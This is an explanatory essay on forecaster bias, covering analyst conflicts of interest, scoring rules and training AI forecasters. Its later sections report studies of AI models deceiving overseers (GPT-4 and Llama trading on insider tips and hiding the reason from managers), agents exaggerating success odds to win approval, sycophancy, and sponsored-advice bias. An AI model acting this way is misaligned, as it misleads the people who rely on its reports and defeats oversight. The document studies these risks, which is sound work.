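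These results do not prove that anyone misreported an opinion. A company choosing between banks may hire the one that thinks most highly of it, and that bank's analyst can then recommend the shares in good faith. Such a bank would be too optimistic about its own clients but not about other banks' clients, which is the pattern in the 14 banks. An analyst who helped to sell a share at $18 may also get attached to that early judgment and find it hard to believe that the share isn't a bargain at $14.

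Michaely and Womack acknowledged that their data could not separate these explanations, so they asked 26 finance professionals to choose between a conflict of interest and sincere optimism by the winning bank. Twenty-three chose the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking and had some reason to prefer the other answer. These responses are informed opinions and do not establish which explanation is correct.

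Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, found that lead underwriters' analysts rated companies more favorably than unaffiliated analysts did. For 2,400 sales of new shares by companies that were already public, they paired the lead underwriter's last rating before the sale with an unaffiliated analyst's rating of the same company, issued within 60 days of it. On a scale from 1 ("strong buy") to 5 ("strong sell"), the underwriters' analysts averaged 1.74 and the others 2.10. Fewer than 1% of the underwriters' ratings were "sell" or "strong sell", compared with almost 6% of the others.

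In the year after a sale, "buy" and "strong buy" ratings moved prices by about the same amount whoever issued them. But when the lead underwriter's analyst said "hold", the price fell 2.2 percentage points more than after another analyst's "hold". Lin and McNichols argue that if underwriters were sincerely optimistic, investors should have discounted their "buy" ratings too. Investors treated an underwriter's "hold" as a "sell" the analyst did not want to put in writing. This evidence is indirect because it shows what investors thought the analysts were doing. But returns after the first few days did not differ significantly between the two groups of analysts, which suggests that investors had judged the ratings about right.

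That last result seems at odds with the 18-point gap in Michaely and Womack's data. The companies in Michaely and Womack's study were new to the market, so investors had little other information about them. Lin and McNichols also stopped counting returns once an analyst changed or dropped a rating, while Michaely and Womack counted a full year regardless. It seems that following a conflicted analyst could cost investors a lot with a new company but little or nothing with an established one.

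The bias also depended on what the analyst was forecasting. Underwriters' analysts forecast almost the same earnings for the current year as other analysts (7.04% of the share price, against 7.09%). Their forecasts of five-year growth were slightly higher, at 21.3% a year against 20.7%, and their recommendations were much more favorable. An earnings forecast can be checked against the actual figure within about a year, while a "buy" rating often has no date or target return. Analysts may have shaded their views where it was hard to catch them, although a sincere optimist could also agree with others about this year and disagree about the next five. A forecasting system's probability for an event in 2040 is more like the "buy" rating than the earnings forecast, because it can't be checked soon.

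### Careers that reward optimism

Employers can spread bias through an industry by choosing whom to promote, even if no individual deliberately distorts a forecast. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) studied earnings forecasts by 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They ranked analysts by their accuracy relative to others covering the same companies, and by how often their forecasts exceeded the average of the other analysts' forecasts. They then examined who moved between ordinary brokerages and the most prestigious ones.

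In a typical year, 7.8% of analysts at prestigious firms moved down to ordinary ones, and being in the least accurate tenth raised that chance by 4.8 percentage points. But among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic tenth were 38% less likely to move down and 90% more likely to move up. Only 2.7% of analysts at ordinary firms moved up in a given year, so the chance for the most optimistic was still only about 5%. Unusual pessimism had no clear effect either way.

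Accuracy mattered less where the banks had the most to gain. The penalty for poor accuracy was smaller for analysts who covered more companies that their employer had underwritten. It also fell from 8.1 points before 1996 to 4.6 points in the late 1990s, when share prices and underwriting boomed. Optimism seemed to matter more in those years, but that change could be due to chance.

Hong and Kubik think brokerages valued optimists because they helped to promote shares. They add that writing a persuasive optimistic report takes some skill, so employers may have been rewarding that skill as well. Either way, a bank that keeps promoting optimists ends up with optimistic research, even if every analyst believes their own forecasts. A deployer could introduce a similar bias by trying several versions of its forecasting system and keeping the one its clients liked best.

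Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts' biased earnings forecasts were consistent with trying to please company managers to get better access to their private information. The pattern held whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment banking business, so banking fees were not the only outside incentive. A forecasting company that depends on the firms it covers for data would have the same incentive to please them.

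According to *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, some analysts deliberately forecast too low because it made their errors more consistent, even though it made their forecasts less accurate. Consistent analysts were less likely to lose standing, and the benefit was greater where more of the investors were institutions. This makes sense if readers can correct for a steady error. An analyst who is always 5 cents too low can be more useful than one who is 3 cents off in an unpredictable direction, because the reader can add the 5 cents back.

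### The 2003 settlement

After the technology boom collapsed, American regulators brought cases against ten of the largest investment firms, alleging that bankers had improperly influenced research from about mid-1999 to mid-2001 or later. They accused three of the firms (Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Salomon Smith Barney) of issuing fraudulent reports. The firms settled for roughly $1.4 billion without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). The total included $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in surrendered gains and $432.5 million for independent research, and the rest went to investor education.

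The settlement also required the firms to separate analysts physically from bankers, and bankers lost any say in analysts' pay, budgets or choice of companies to cover. Analysts could no longer help pitch for underwriting business. For five years, each firm had to offer its customers research from at least three independent providers. Each also had to publish its analysts' past ratings and price targets, so that investors could compare their records.

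The evidence is mixed on whether independent research is better. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007), in *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, found that independent firms' "buy" recommendations beat the banks' by 0.031 percentage points a day from January 1996 to June 2003, or almost 8 points a year. But the banks' "hold" and "sell" recommendations were better than the independents' by 4.5 points a year, according to the University of Michigan's *Buying stocks?*. Both results would follow if bank analysts put off downgrading a share until the news was very bad. Their "buy" lists would then include shares that deserved a "hold", and their "hold" lists would include shares that deserved a "sell". Most of the underperformance of the banks' "buy" ratings came after technology shares peaked, when the most shares needed downgrading.

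Not everyone thought the old conflicts were harmful. *Conflict or Credibility* argues that favorable research let companies convey good inside news that securities law made too risky to state directly. If that were the main effect, underwriters' recommendations should have done better than other analysts', especially for new companies, but Michaely and Womack found that they did worse. Lin and McNichols's data do contain slight evidence of the effect. In the second year after a share sale, prices rose 1.4 percentage points more when the lead underwriter issued a "strong buy" than when other analysts did.

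Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, examined what changed after the settlement and related rules. Favorable ratings became rarer and more informative. Analysts whose banks had a relationship with a company were no longer more likely than others to rate it favorably, but were still reluctant to rate it unfavorably. Many brokerages also replaced their five-grade scales with three grades, and recommendations as a whole became less informative. The reforms seem to have reduced the bias but also made ratings less detailed. It is hard to say how much of this the rules caused, because they arrived just after a crash that had discredited optimistic forecasts.

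On 5 December 2025, the SEC agreed to end the remaining restrictions of the Global Research Analyst Settlement, partly because an industry-wide rule from 2015 covers the same conflicts (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). The court approved the change, according to *Global Research Analyst Settlement Retirement* from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The settlement's restrictions included a firewall on communication between analysts and bankers, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda argued, in a statement that Mondo Visione reprinted, that the newer rules are no weaker than the settlement's and that the change would lead to more research coverage.

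### Who corrects for the bias

In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) used trade size on the New York Stock Exchange to separate large investors from small ones, and found that the two groups read analysts' ratings differently. Large investors treated each rating as one step lower than stated. They bought after a "strong buy", did not react to a "buy", and sold after a "hold". They discounted ratings even more when the analyst's bank had underwritten the shares. Small investors took the ratings literally, buying after both "buy" and "strong buy" and not reacting to "hold".

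Small investors may have been naive, or they may have decided that working out each analyst's conflicts of interest wasn't worth the effort. Either way, the people with the least time to study a forecaster bear most of the harm from its bias. Most readers of a free public forecast are probably in that position.

One seemingly obvious remedy is to tell readers about the conflict, which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. When advisers were paid for high guesses, the guesser was sometimes told so.

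In an experiment by Cain and colleagues, disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest made their advice worse. For jars holding between $10 and $30, advisers whose conflict was disclosed suggested values about $4 higher, on average, than advisers whose conflict was hidden. The people guessing the jars' values discounted this advice, but by less than the extra exaggeration, so they made larger errors and the advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who expect a discount have to exaggerate more to get the same result, and that they may also feel freer to exaggerate once they have given fair warning.

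The advisers in this game had small sums at stake and no clients to lose, so a professional might behave better. The first reason would apply to any deployer that wants to move readers' beliefs. The second depends on a person feeling excused, so it applies more obviously to a deployer's staff than to its model. Readers also can't work out how much to discount a forecast from a bare notice that the deployer "may hold positions".

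### A chance of rain

Weather forecasters' probabilities can also be skewed, even though they have no shares to promote. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of the American broadcaster's forecasts at 42 locations with the weather that followed. In forecasts for the next few days, middling and fairly high probabilities were well calibrated, but low ones were not. When the broadcaster gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time.

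The likely motive is the same as the flood firm's. People blame the forecaster if they get soaked after being told the chance of rain was 5%, but they seldom complain about carrying an umbrella for nothing. The data are not enough to confirm this motive, since a fault in how the broadcaster produced small probabilities could have created the same pattern.

The Weather Channel's error is troubling because it was so easy to check. In 100 forecasts of a 20% chance of rain, an honest forecaster would see about 20 wet days, give or take four. Seeing only five would reveal an obvious error, and new results come in every day. Stock analysts were most careful with forecasts that events would soon test. The Weather Channel's example suggests that quick results are not enough to keep forecasters honest if the audience doesn't track accuracy or prefers the error.

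### How far the comparison holds for AI systems

It was hard to rule out that bank analysts were sincerely optimistic about their clients, because nobody could ask an analyst in 1991 to rate the same company twice, once as a client and once as a non-client. A tester can do this with an AI system by running it twice on each of 100 companies, with the same evidence, changing only a line that says whether the company is a client of the deployer. If that line has no effect, the client version should give the higher forecast in 50 of the pairs, give or take five. A count of 65 would be strong evidence of bias, and the system's prior opinion of the companies could not explain it, because that opinion is the same in both runs.

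The test covers only the model, not what the deployer does with its answers, and the tester needs the version that customers actually get.

A more serious difference is that a forecasting system can give its answers privately. Every study above relied on a shared archive of what analysts had published. A forecasting system can give a client 70% and a member of the public 55% for the same event on the same day, and neither will see the other's answer. Unless the deployer keeps records and lets someone examine them, nobody can check the system's forecasts for bias as Michaely and Womack checked the underwriters' recommendations.

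Forecasting errors do more harm when many firms use the same AI system. Suppose 100 analysts each misjudge a probability by about 10 points, independently. Their average will typically be off by only about one point, and an analyst with an unusual bias will stand out. If 100 brokerages instead publish forecasts from one AI system with the same 10-point error, their average will be off by the full 10 points.

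## Paying for accuracy with proper scoring rules

Investment banks paid analysts partly for accuracy and partly for winning business, and the business incentive seems to have skewed their ratings. A customer who pays only for accuracy avoids that problem but still needs a formula that rewards honest reports. Suppose the customer pays $1 times the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster that believes an event is 70% likely expects to earn 58 cents if it reports 70% and 70 cents if it reports 100%, so this formula rewards false certainty. Under a *proper scoring rule*, the forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting the probability it believes.

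### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

The quadratic rule subtracts the squared error used in Brier scores from 1, so that higher is better. For a report *r* and an outcome *x* of 1 or 0, the score is:

1 − (*r* − *x*)²

Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability is *p*. The squared error will be (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects an error of:

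*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

A forecaster that believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r* expects a squared error of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the report has no effect on it. The second term is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster minimizes its expected error by reporting what it believes. A forecaster that believes 70% expects an error of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.25 if it reports 90%.

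The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln *r* if the event happens and ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't. The expected score is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), which also peaks at *r* = *p*. This rule punishes extreme errors much more than the quadratic rule does. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 70%. Reporting 99% instead of 90% roughly doubles its expected loss from misreporting under the quadratic rule (from 0.04 to 0.08), but makes it five times as large under the logarithmic rule (from 0.15 to 0.78). A forecaster that reports 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) notes that the logarithmic rule is less attractive for payments because it has no lower limit, and nobody can pay an unlimited penalty.

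Developers also use such scores as training rewards, but the incentives are easiest to see when the forecaster works for money.

### What an outside stake does to the report

The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about its score. Suppose instead that a deployer holds 200 contracts, and that their price rises by 1 cent for each percentage point in its published forecast. Raising the report from 0 to 1 would then be worth *s* = $200. The customer's payment falls by *k* times the squared error. Leaving out amounts that the deployer can't change, its expected gain is:

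*sr* − *k*(*r* − *p*)²

This is largest when *s* = 2*k*(*r* − *p*), so the best report is:

*r* = *p* + *s*/(2*k*)

If the system's forecast is 70% and *k* is $500, the deployer reports 90%. If *k* is $5,000, it reports 72%.

A larger penalty never eliminates the exaggeration, because a small enough exaggeration always gains the deployer more than it costs. The first percentage point gains the deployer $2 and costs it 5 cents when *k* is $500, or 50 cents when *k* is $5,000. Large penalties also require large payments. With *k* at $5,000, the deployer has to earn $2,000 more from an honest 70% forecast if the event happens than if it doesn't. If the deployer held 200,000 contracts, keeping the exaggeration to two points would require a $2 million difference.

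Readers who know *s* and *k* can correct the forecast. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) point out in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that under the quadratic rule, a stake of this kind shifts every report by the same amount, so publishing that amount is enough to let readers undo the shift. As in Kartik's model, the correction fails near the top of the scale, because when *k* is $500, every forecast above 80% is reported as 100%.

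Readers who don't know the stake can detect the bias only from the record of past forecasts. The number of forecasts needed is proportional to the inverse square of the bias, so a two-point exaggeration takes about 100 times as many forecasts to detect as a 20-point one. Raising *k* makes the bias smaller and therefore harder to detect.

### Paying a forecaster not to stay silent

A scoring rule affects what a forecaster reports only if the forecaster chooses to report. In the 40-cent example, the forecast's private value was $200, so a customer who wants it published before the deployer trades must offer an expected payment of at least that much.

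Adding a flat $200 to a proper scoring rule would keep the deployer honest, but it would also attract forecasters who copy the market price. The customer could instead pay for improvement on that price, at *k* times the difference between the market's squared error and the forecaster's. Copying the price then earns nothing, and an honest forecaster who assigns probability *p* expects to earn *k*(*p* − 0.4)². With *k* at $2,222, a 70% forecast has the required expected payment of $200.

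The same rule pays too little for less surprising forecasts. A 50% forecast would earn only $22, but keeping it secret would be worth $67 if publication moved the price two-thirds of the way to the forecast, as in the original example. The deployer would publish only forecasts at least 30 points from the market price.

The customer also may not know how much secrecy is worth to the deployer. If the deployer could still buy 10,000 contracts at the old price, it would want $2,000 to publish the forecast. If it had already bought all the contracts it wanted, it would lose nothing by publishing and might do so for free.

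### Subtracting a known stake

If the customer knows what the forecaster stands to gain from a decision, it can deduct that amount from the payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. She will rent the hall if rain is likely enough, and the weather forecaster may get a kickback from the hall's owner.

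Suppose the mayor's threshold is a 50% chance of rain, the kickback is $50 and *k* is $500. A forecaster who believes 40% loses $5 in expected score by reporting 50% but gains the $50 kickback, so he lies. He gains by lying whenever his true forecast is between about 18% and 50%. If the mayor deducts $50 from his pay whenever she rents the hall, he no longer gains from changing her decision, and honesty is his best choice again. Boutilier proves that every proper payment rule in this setting is a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision.

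The mayor doesn't have to reveal her threshold in advance. She only has to promise the deduction, and the forecaster must be able to check what she decided. But if he expects her to rent the hall without a forecast, he can stay silent and keep the $50. To be sure of getting a report, she must pay him enough that reporting honestly leaves him at least as well off as getting his favorite decision would.

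The deduction also has to be the right size. If the kickback could be anything from $40 to $60 and the mayor deducts $50, the forecaster may still gain or lose up to $10 when she rents the hall. He might then misreport his forecast if his true estimate is within 14 points of the threshold. This does limited damage, because near the threshold the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall. Boutilier suggests making the penalty for misreporting steeper around such thresholds, where a lie can change the decision.

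A deployer with a secret trading account is harder to handle because the customer may not know whether the deployer has bet on the event or against it, and so may not know which way to adjust the payment.

### When the stake is private

In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes consider a city that asks experts about the risk of extreme weather before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. Some experts have ties to construction companies, while others own property that would lose value if the barriers were built. If the city doesn't know these interests, no finite budget for accuracy payments can guarantee an undistorted decision unless the city ignores the experts. For small stakes, the unavoidable distortion is proportional to the experts' total stake divided by the budget, so doubling the budget halves the distortion.

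Consulting more experts also reduces the distortion, but only if their total stake doesn't grow with their number. Suppose the city replaces one expert with ten who each have the same interest in a larger barrier as the first. Each has a tenth of the influence but also gets a tenth of the accuracy budget, so each exaggerates as much as the original expert did, and the average forecast is just as biased. Additional experts help if they have no stake, or if their stakes are opposed.

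Bribes are easier to prevent. In this model, a construction company bribes an expert by promising a share of everything the city spends, but the company gains only from the extra spending that the bribe causes. If the accuracy payments are large enough, a bribe changes the forecast too little to be worth its cost, so the company doesn't offer one. Similarly, large enough accuracy payments might stop a client from buying a favorable forecast, but they wouldn't remove the incentive to distort forecasts that a deployer's own trades create.

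### Allowing for exaggeration

A decision-maker can sometimes compensate for false reports by raising the standard for approval. Lovén and Tarkoma consider an AI agent that reports its chance of success when it asks for permission to act. The agent earns a score for accuracy and also values approval. In their main example, the decision-maker wants to approve any action with at least a 40% chance of success.

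In the example, approval could be worth $45 to the agent and *k* could be $500. An agent will then exaggerate by up to 30 percentage points to get approval, because 500 × 0.3² = 45. If the overseer approves only reports of 70% or more, every agent with a true chance between 40% and 70% reports exactly 70%. Agents below 40% would lose more by lying than approval is worth, and those above 70% can get approval by telling the truth. The overseer approves exactly the right actions even though many of the reports are false.

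The overseer must know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If approval is really worth $80 to the agent, agents with a 30% chance will also report 70%. If it is worth $20, those below 50% won't report 70%. Above $180, an agent with a chance somewhat below 40% would be willing to report 100% to get approval, so no threshold works. The best solution Lovén and Tarkoma can offer in that case is to approve reports of 100% only some of the time. For a real AI system, these values come from training, and the overseer can only estimate them.

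This approach works when the report is used only to decide on approval. It would work badly for public forecasts, because a reader who saw 70% couldn't tell whether the true forecast was 41% or 69%.

### Contests that reward only the winner

Forecasting tournaments often use a proper scoring rule and then give the prize to whoever has the best score. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) show in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that forecasters who want to beat each other should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0% or 100%.

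*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, and her competitor believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

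Real contestants choose their entries strategically. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, modeled his competitors' entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy unless chance helps to pick the winner. Their solution is a lottery, which builds on a payment scheme from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. With *n* forecasters and a score between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning is:

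1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, and its chance of winning rises in proportion to its own score, so it should maximize its expected score by telling the truth. In the two-person example, the first forecaster now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%. The score must be bounded, which rules out the logarithmic rule.

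The drawback is that skill has little effect on who wins. With *n* entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster would win less than 1% of the time in a contest with 274 entrants, the number of bots in Metaculus's summer test. Witkowski and colleagues also offer a version that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster almost always wins. But honesty is guaranteed only if learning about one question wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about another, which is unlikely when, for example, 50 questions all depend on one election.

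### Why more questions are not enough

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best forecaster may have reason to misreport even in a long contest, where luck averages out. A forecaster who is far ahead can protect the lead by making less confident forecasts, rather than more confident ones.

Suppose the leader knows which outcome of each event has a 90% chance, while the other contestants know nothing and always report 50%, which gives them an average squared error of 0.25. A leader who honestly reports 90% beats that score only if fewer than 30% of the likely outcomes fail to happen. Reporting 70% instead raises that limit to 40%. Monroe and colleagues prove that reporting 70% is better than any nearly honest strategy when there are at least 32 questions and the other contestants are also nearly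 honest.

Hedging can improve the leader's chance of winning very little. With 32 questions, the leader in this example would win more than 99.9% of the time by reporting honestly, and would probably do so if accuracy mattered at all. Hedging helps more in a short contest with a smaller lead. If the likely outcomes have only a 70% chance and there are 12 questions, reporting 60% instead of 70% raises the leader's chance of winning from 72% to 88%.

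Monroe and colleagues also found that two closely matched forecasters will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's score. But a long contest usually doesn't stay close, because the better forecaster pulls ahead. In a larger group of good forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others, so Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return. They suggest revealing less on the leaderboard during a contest, since contestants have the most reason to misreport when they know they are far ahead or far behind.

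Exaggeration doesn't always make the combined forecast worse. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, probably because simple averages tend to be too cautious, but they add that better ways of combining forecasts can make use of honest reports.

### AI leaderboards

AI forecasting benchmarks have the same weakness when developers care mainly about first place. *Foresight Arena* (2026) scores AI agents with a proper rule to separate forecasting skill from trading skill. It cites an experiment in which six models traded with real money for 57 days and lost 16% to 31% on Kalshi but only about 1% on average on Polymarket, so profits depended on more than forecast quality. But even under a proper rule, honest forecasts may not be the best strategy if the reward depends on ranking.

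A high ranking also partly reflects luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that when a model is picked for having the best observed score, that score tends to overstate how good it is. If 20 systems are equally good, and luck typically moves each one's score independently by 0.005 Brier points, the top one will look about 0.009 points better than it is. That is more than half the gap between superforecasters and the best models earlier in 2026. The paper recommends publishing a range of plausible ranks for each model, which would give developers less reason to gamble for a tiny lead.

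Testing systems over several separate periods, as Paleka and colleagues suggest, would also discourage gambling. In their example, a gamble on a coin-toss election succeeds half the time in one period, but gambles like it would succeed in all of three unrelated periods only 12.5% of the time. It is unclear whether current systems gamble this way, because they often aren't consistent enough to carry one assumption through all their answers. A developer could still gamble by entering two versions that each assume a different candidate will win, since one of them would be sure to look very accurate.

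Some scoring systems even reward forecasters for skipping questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question with a true probability between 20% and 80% to protect its average, even if it knows that probability exactly. A perfect forecast of a coin toss, for example, has an expected error of 0.25, which would make the average worse. A benchmark can prevent this by requiring an answer to every question, but a company that advertises its average score can choose which questions to answer in public.

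## What training teaches a model about reporting its forecasts

Developers can use a proper scoring rule to train a forecaster as well as to pay one. They ask a model about events whose outcomes they already know, score its answers, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, can teach a model to report accurate probabilities, but it can also teach worse habits if the developer rewards something other than accuracy.

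### Training on questions with known answers

In its March 2026 post with Thinking Machines Lab, Mantic describes training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date. The questions came from August 2024 to December 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, so Mantic could score its forecasts against outcomes it had not seen. The model made eight forecasts for each question and received a reward for each one based on the Brier score. Forecasts with a reward above the average of the eight became more likely, and the others became less likely.

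For example, a model might face ten similar questions, seven of which turn out "yes", and sometimes answer 60% and sometimes 80%. Under the quadratic rule, the 80% answer scores 0.06 above the average of the two answers' scores when the event happens and 0.14 below it when it doesn't. Relative to that average, answering 80% on all ten questions would gain 7 × 0.06 and lose 3 × 0.14. Both come to 0.42, so training favors neither answer, and an answer of 70% would score higher overall than either.

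Developers often divide these gains and losses by the spread of scores on each question, which can remove a proper scoring rule's incentive to report honest probabilities. In the example, the 80% answer would then gain one unit seven times and lose one unit three times, so training would push the model toward 100%. Mantic left this step out.

The model's average score on test questions from a 2025 tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. On this scale, answering 50% every time would score 0 and perfect foresight would score 100. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained on questions generated from daily news. They found that rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, so they added a Brier-type score to the reward.

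The reward also has to discourage the model from withholding forecasts. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a worked example with 1,024 training questions, gives malformed answers a score of 0. This discourages malformed answers only if real forecasts usually score higher. If the reward were the negative squared error, almost every real forecast would score below 0, and the model could learn to avoid giving one.

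By November, Mantic was also training a model to do its own research, which required more questions than the public platforms could supply. According to the later post from Thinking Machines Lab, about 848,000 numerical questions resolved on three platforms in 2026, but only about 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates and unsuitable questions. Mantic generated 45,000 more from the news. It also built search tools that return only what was available on the date of each question, because otherwise training could reward the model for looking up the answer.

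Luck is harder to remove. In a simulation in the same post, an overconfident forecast beat a calibrated one 60% of the time, although the calibrated forecast scored much better on average. *We Should Be Scaling RL on Forecasting* argues that this noise averages out over many questions. Mantic reduces it by mixing in a second reward, the score the forecast would earn on average if a reference forecast from several leading models were correct.

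This second reward can change which report is best. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the model's estimate, *m* the reference forecast it expects, and *w* the weight on the real outcome. With the logarithmic rule, the report that earns the most on average is:

*r* = *wp* + (1 − *w*)*m*

If the two rewards count equally, a model that thinks an event is 70% likely and expects a reference forecast of 50% does best by reporting 60%. This does little harm if the reference forecasts are right on average, and Mantic's model did get better at predicting real outcomes. But the trained model will also tend to learn any mistake that the leading models share.

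### Why a training reward is not a payment

The deployer in the 40-cent example wanted $200 to publish its forecast because it could earn that much by keeping the forecast secret. A model in training has no such alternative. Its score only determines which of its answers become more likely, and the model doesn't receive the score as income or decide whether it is worth the effort.

Honest reporting is, in one respect, easier to achieve through training than through payment. A payment must outweigh any competing interest the forecaster already has, and it works only while someone keeps paying. Training can produce a model that has no competing interest and keeps reporting honestly after the scoring stops.

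Training can shape a model only through the questions it includes. Mantic's first set of training questions covered events that had resolved by the time of training, so it couldn't directly check a forecast for 2040. Two models can also earn identical scores when one reports its best estimate and the other reports whatever it expects to score well. If the score comes from real outcomes and a proper scoring rule, both models give the same forecast. Their forecasts may differ when a person or another AI system does the grading.

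### Rewarding trading profit

Suppose a developer rewards a model for profits on fixed-size bets at past market prices. When the price is 40 cents, the model buys whether its estimate is 45% or 95%, so the reward teaches it which side of the price to choose but little about the exact probability. The reward does not teach the model to deceive other traders, because past prices cannot respond to its forecasts.

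Training can teach a model to misreport its forecasts if the model trades for profit in a simulated market where other traders read what it publishes. If it actually forecasts 70%, publishing 30% before buying would lower the price and earn it more than publishing 70%. Training would then strengthen the lie, even if the model didn't want money.

The best-known experiment on dishonest AI traders used a prompt rather than a training reward. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio. GPT-4 was given a tip about an unannounced merger and told that management disapproved of insider trading. In many runs it traded on the tip anyway, and then consistently hid the reason from its manager.

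Results with other models have varied. *When Agents Collude* (2026) describes a run in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, bought the shares, planned a report that would preserve "plausible deniability" and told its manager it had just been lucky. Claude models did not make the trade in later tests. A commenter on *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a study of whether AI models would misuse customers' money, reported failed attempts to reproduce the first part of the WhiteStone experiment.

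*Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* may explain some of the disagreement. It reran the scenario in 36 wordings that kept the same dilemma but changed details such as the characters' names, and the rate of insider trading varied considerably. The rate in any one version is therefore a poor guide to how a model would behave at a real firm. Models trained after 2023 may also have read about the experiment, so they could be refusing only because they recognize the test.

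### Rewarding user approval

If a developer rewards answers that users like, and users like hearing that they are right, training will reward agreement. Researchers call excessive agreement *sycophancy*. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as moving further toward the user's view than the evidence justifies. Some movement can be justified because a user's opinion can be evidence, such as an experienced diplomat's opinion about a treaty.

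*BASIL* (2025) separated the effect of the information in an opinion from the effect of whose opinion it is by attributing the same kind of belief either to the user or to someone else. The models' probabilities moved much further toward a belief when it was attributed to the user, so the information in the opinion did not fully explain the shift.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures the effect in ordinary language. It uses prompts about 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seems to believe each one, and has other AI models estimate the probability that each answer conveys. A score of 20 means that this probability moves about a fifth as far as the user's belief, in log-odds.

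The table gives the scores of six leading models from August 2026. The percentages show what each score would imply for a model that answers 50% to a neutral user and then hears from a user who seems 90% sure.

| Model | In conversation | When given a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 (51%) | 19 (60%) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 (53%) | 17 (59%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 (54%) | 18 (60%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 (58%) | 34 (68%) |
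| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 (59%) | 65 (81%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 (65%) | 70 (82%) |

All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested deferred more to users who gave them a task than to users who asked a question. The truth mattered in every task. In one, a doctor who has misread a patient's symptoms asks for a report supporting discharge. The same problem arises when a forecasting customer asks for a memo on why a drug will win approval.

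The exact scores depend on which AI model judges the answers, though the rankings are fairly stable. A model that ignored all new evidence would also score low, so a low score doesn't prove good judgment.

These tests measure finished models, so they don't show that rewards for approval caused the sycophancy. A 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which Botas and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. It found that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

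### Sponsored advice

A developer could reward a model for each sale that follows its advice. That reward would favor whatever wording sold the most, unless the developer also penalized the model for misleading customers. A deployer can create a similar incentive without training by instructing the model to favor the deployer's sponsors.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as travel agents for a company that earned commissions from certain airlines. The prompt encouraged the models to favor those airlines but didn't require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a much cheaper one. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

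*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft say advertising should not influence their chatbots' answers. The flight experiment therefore shows what could happen if a deployer gave such an instruction, not what these companies do now.

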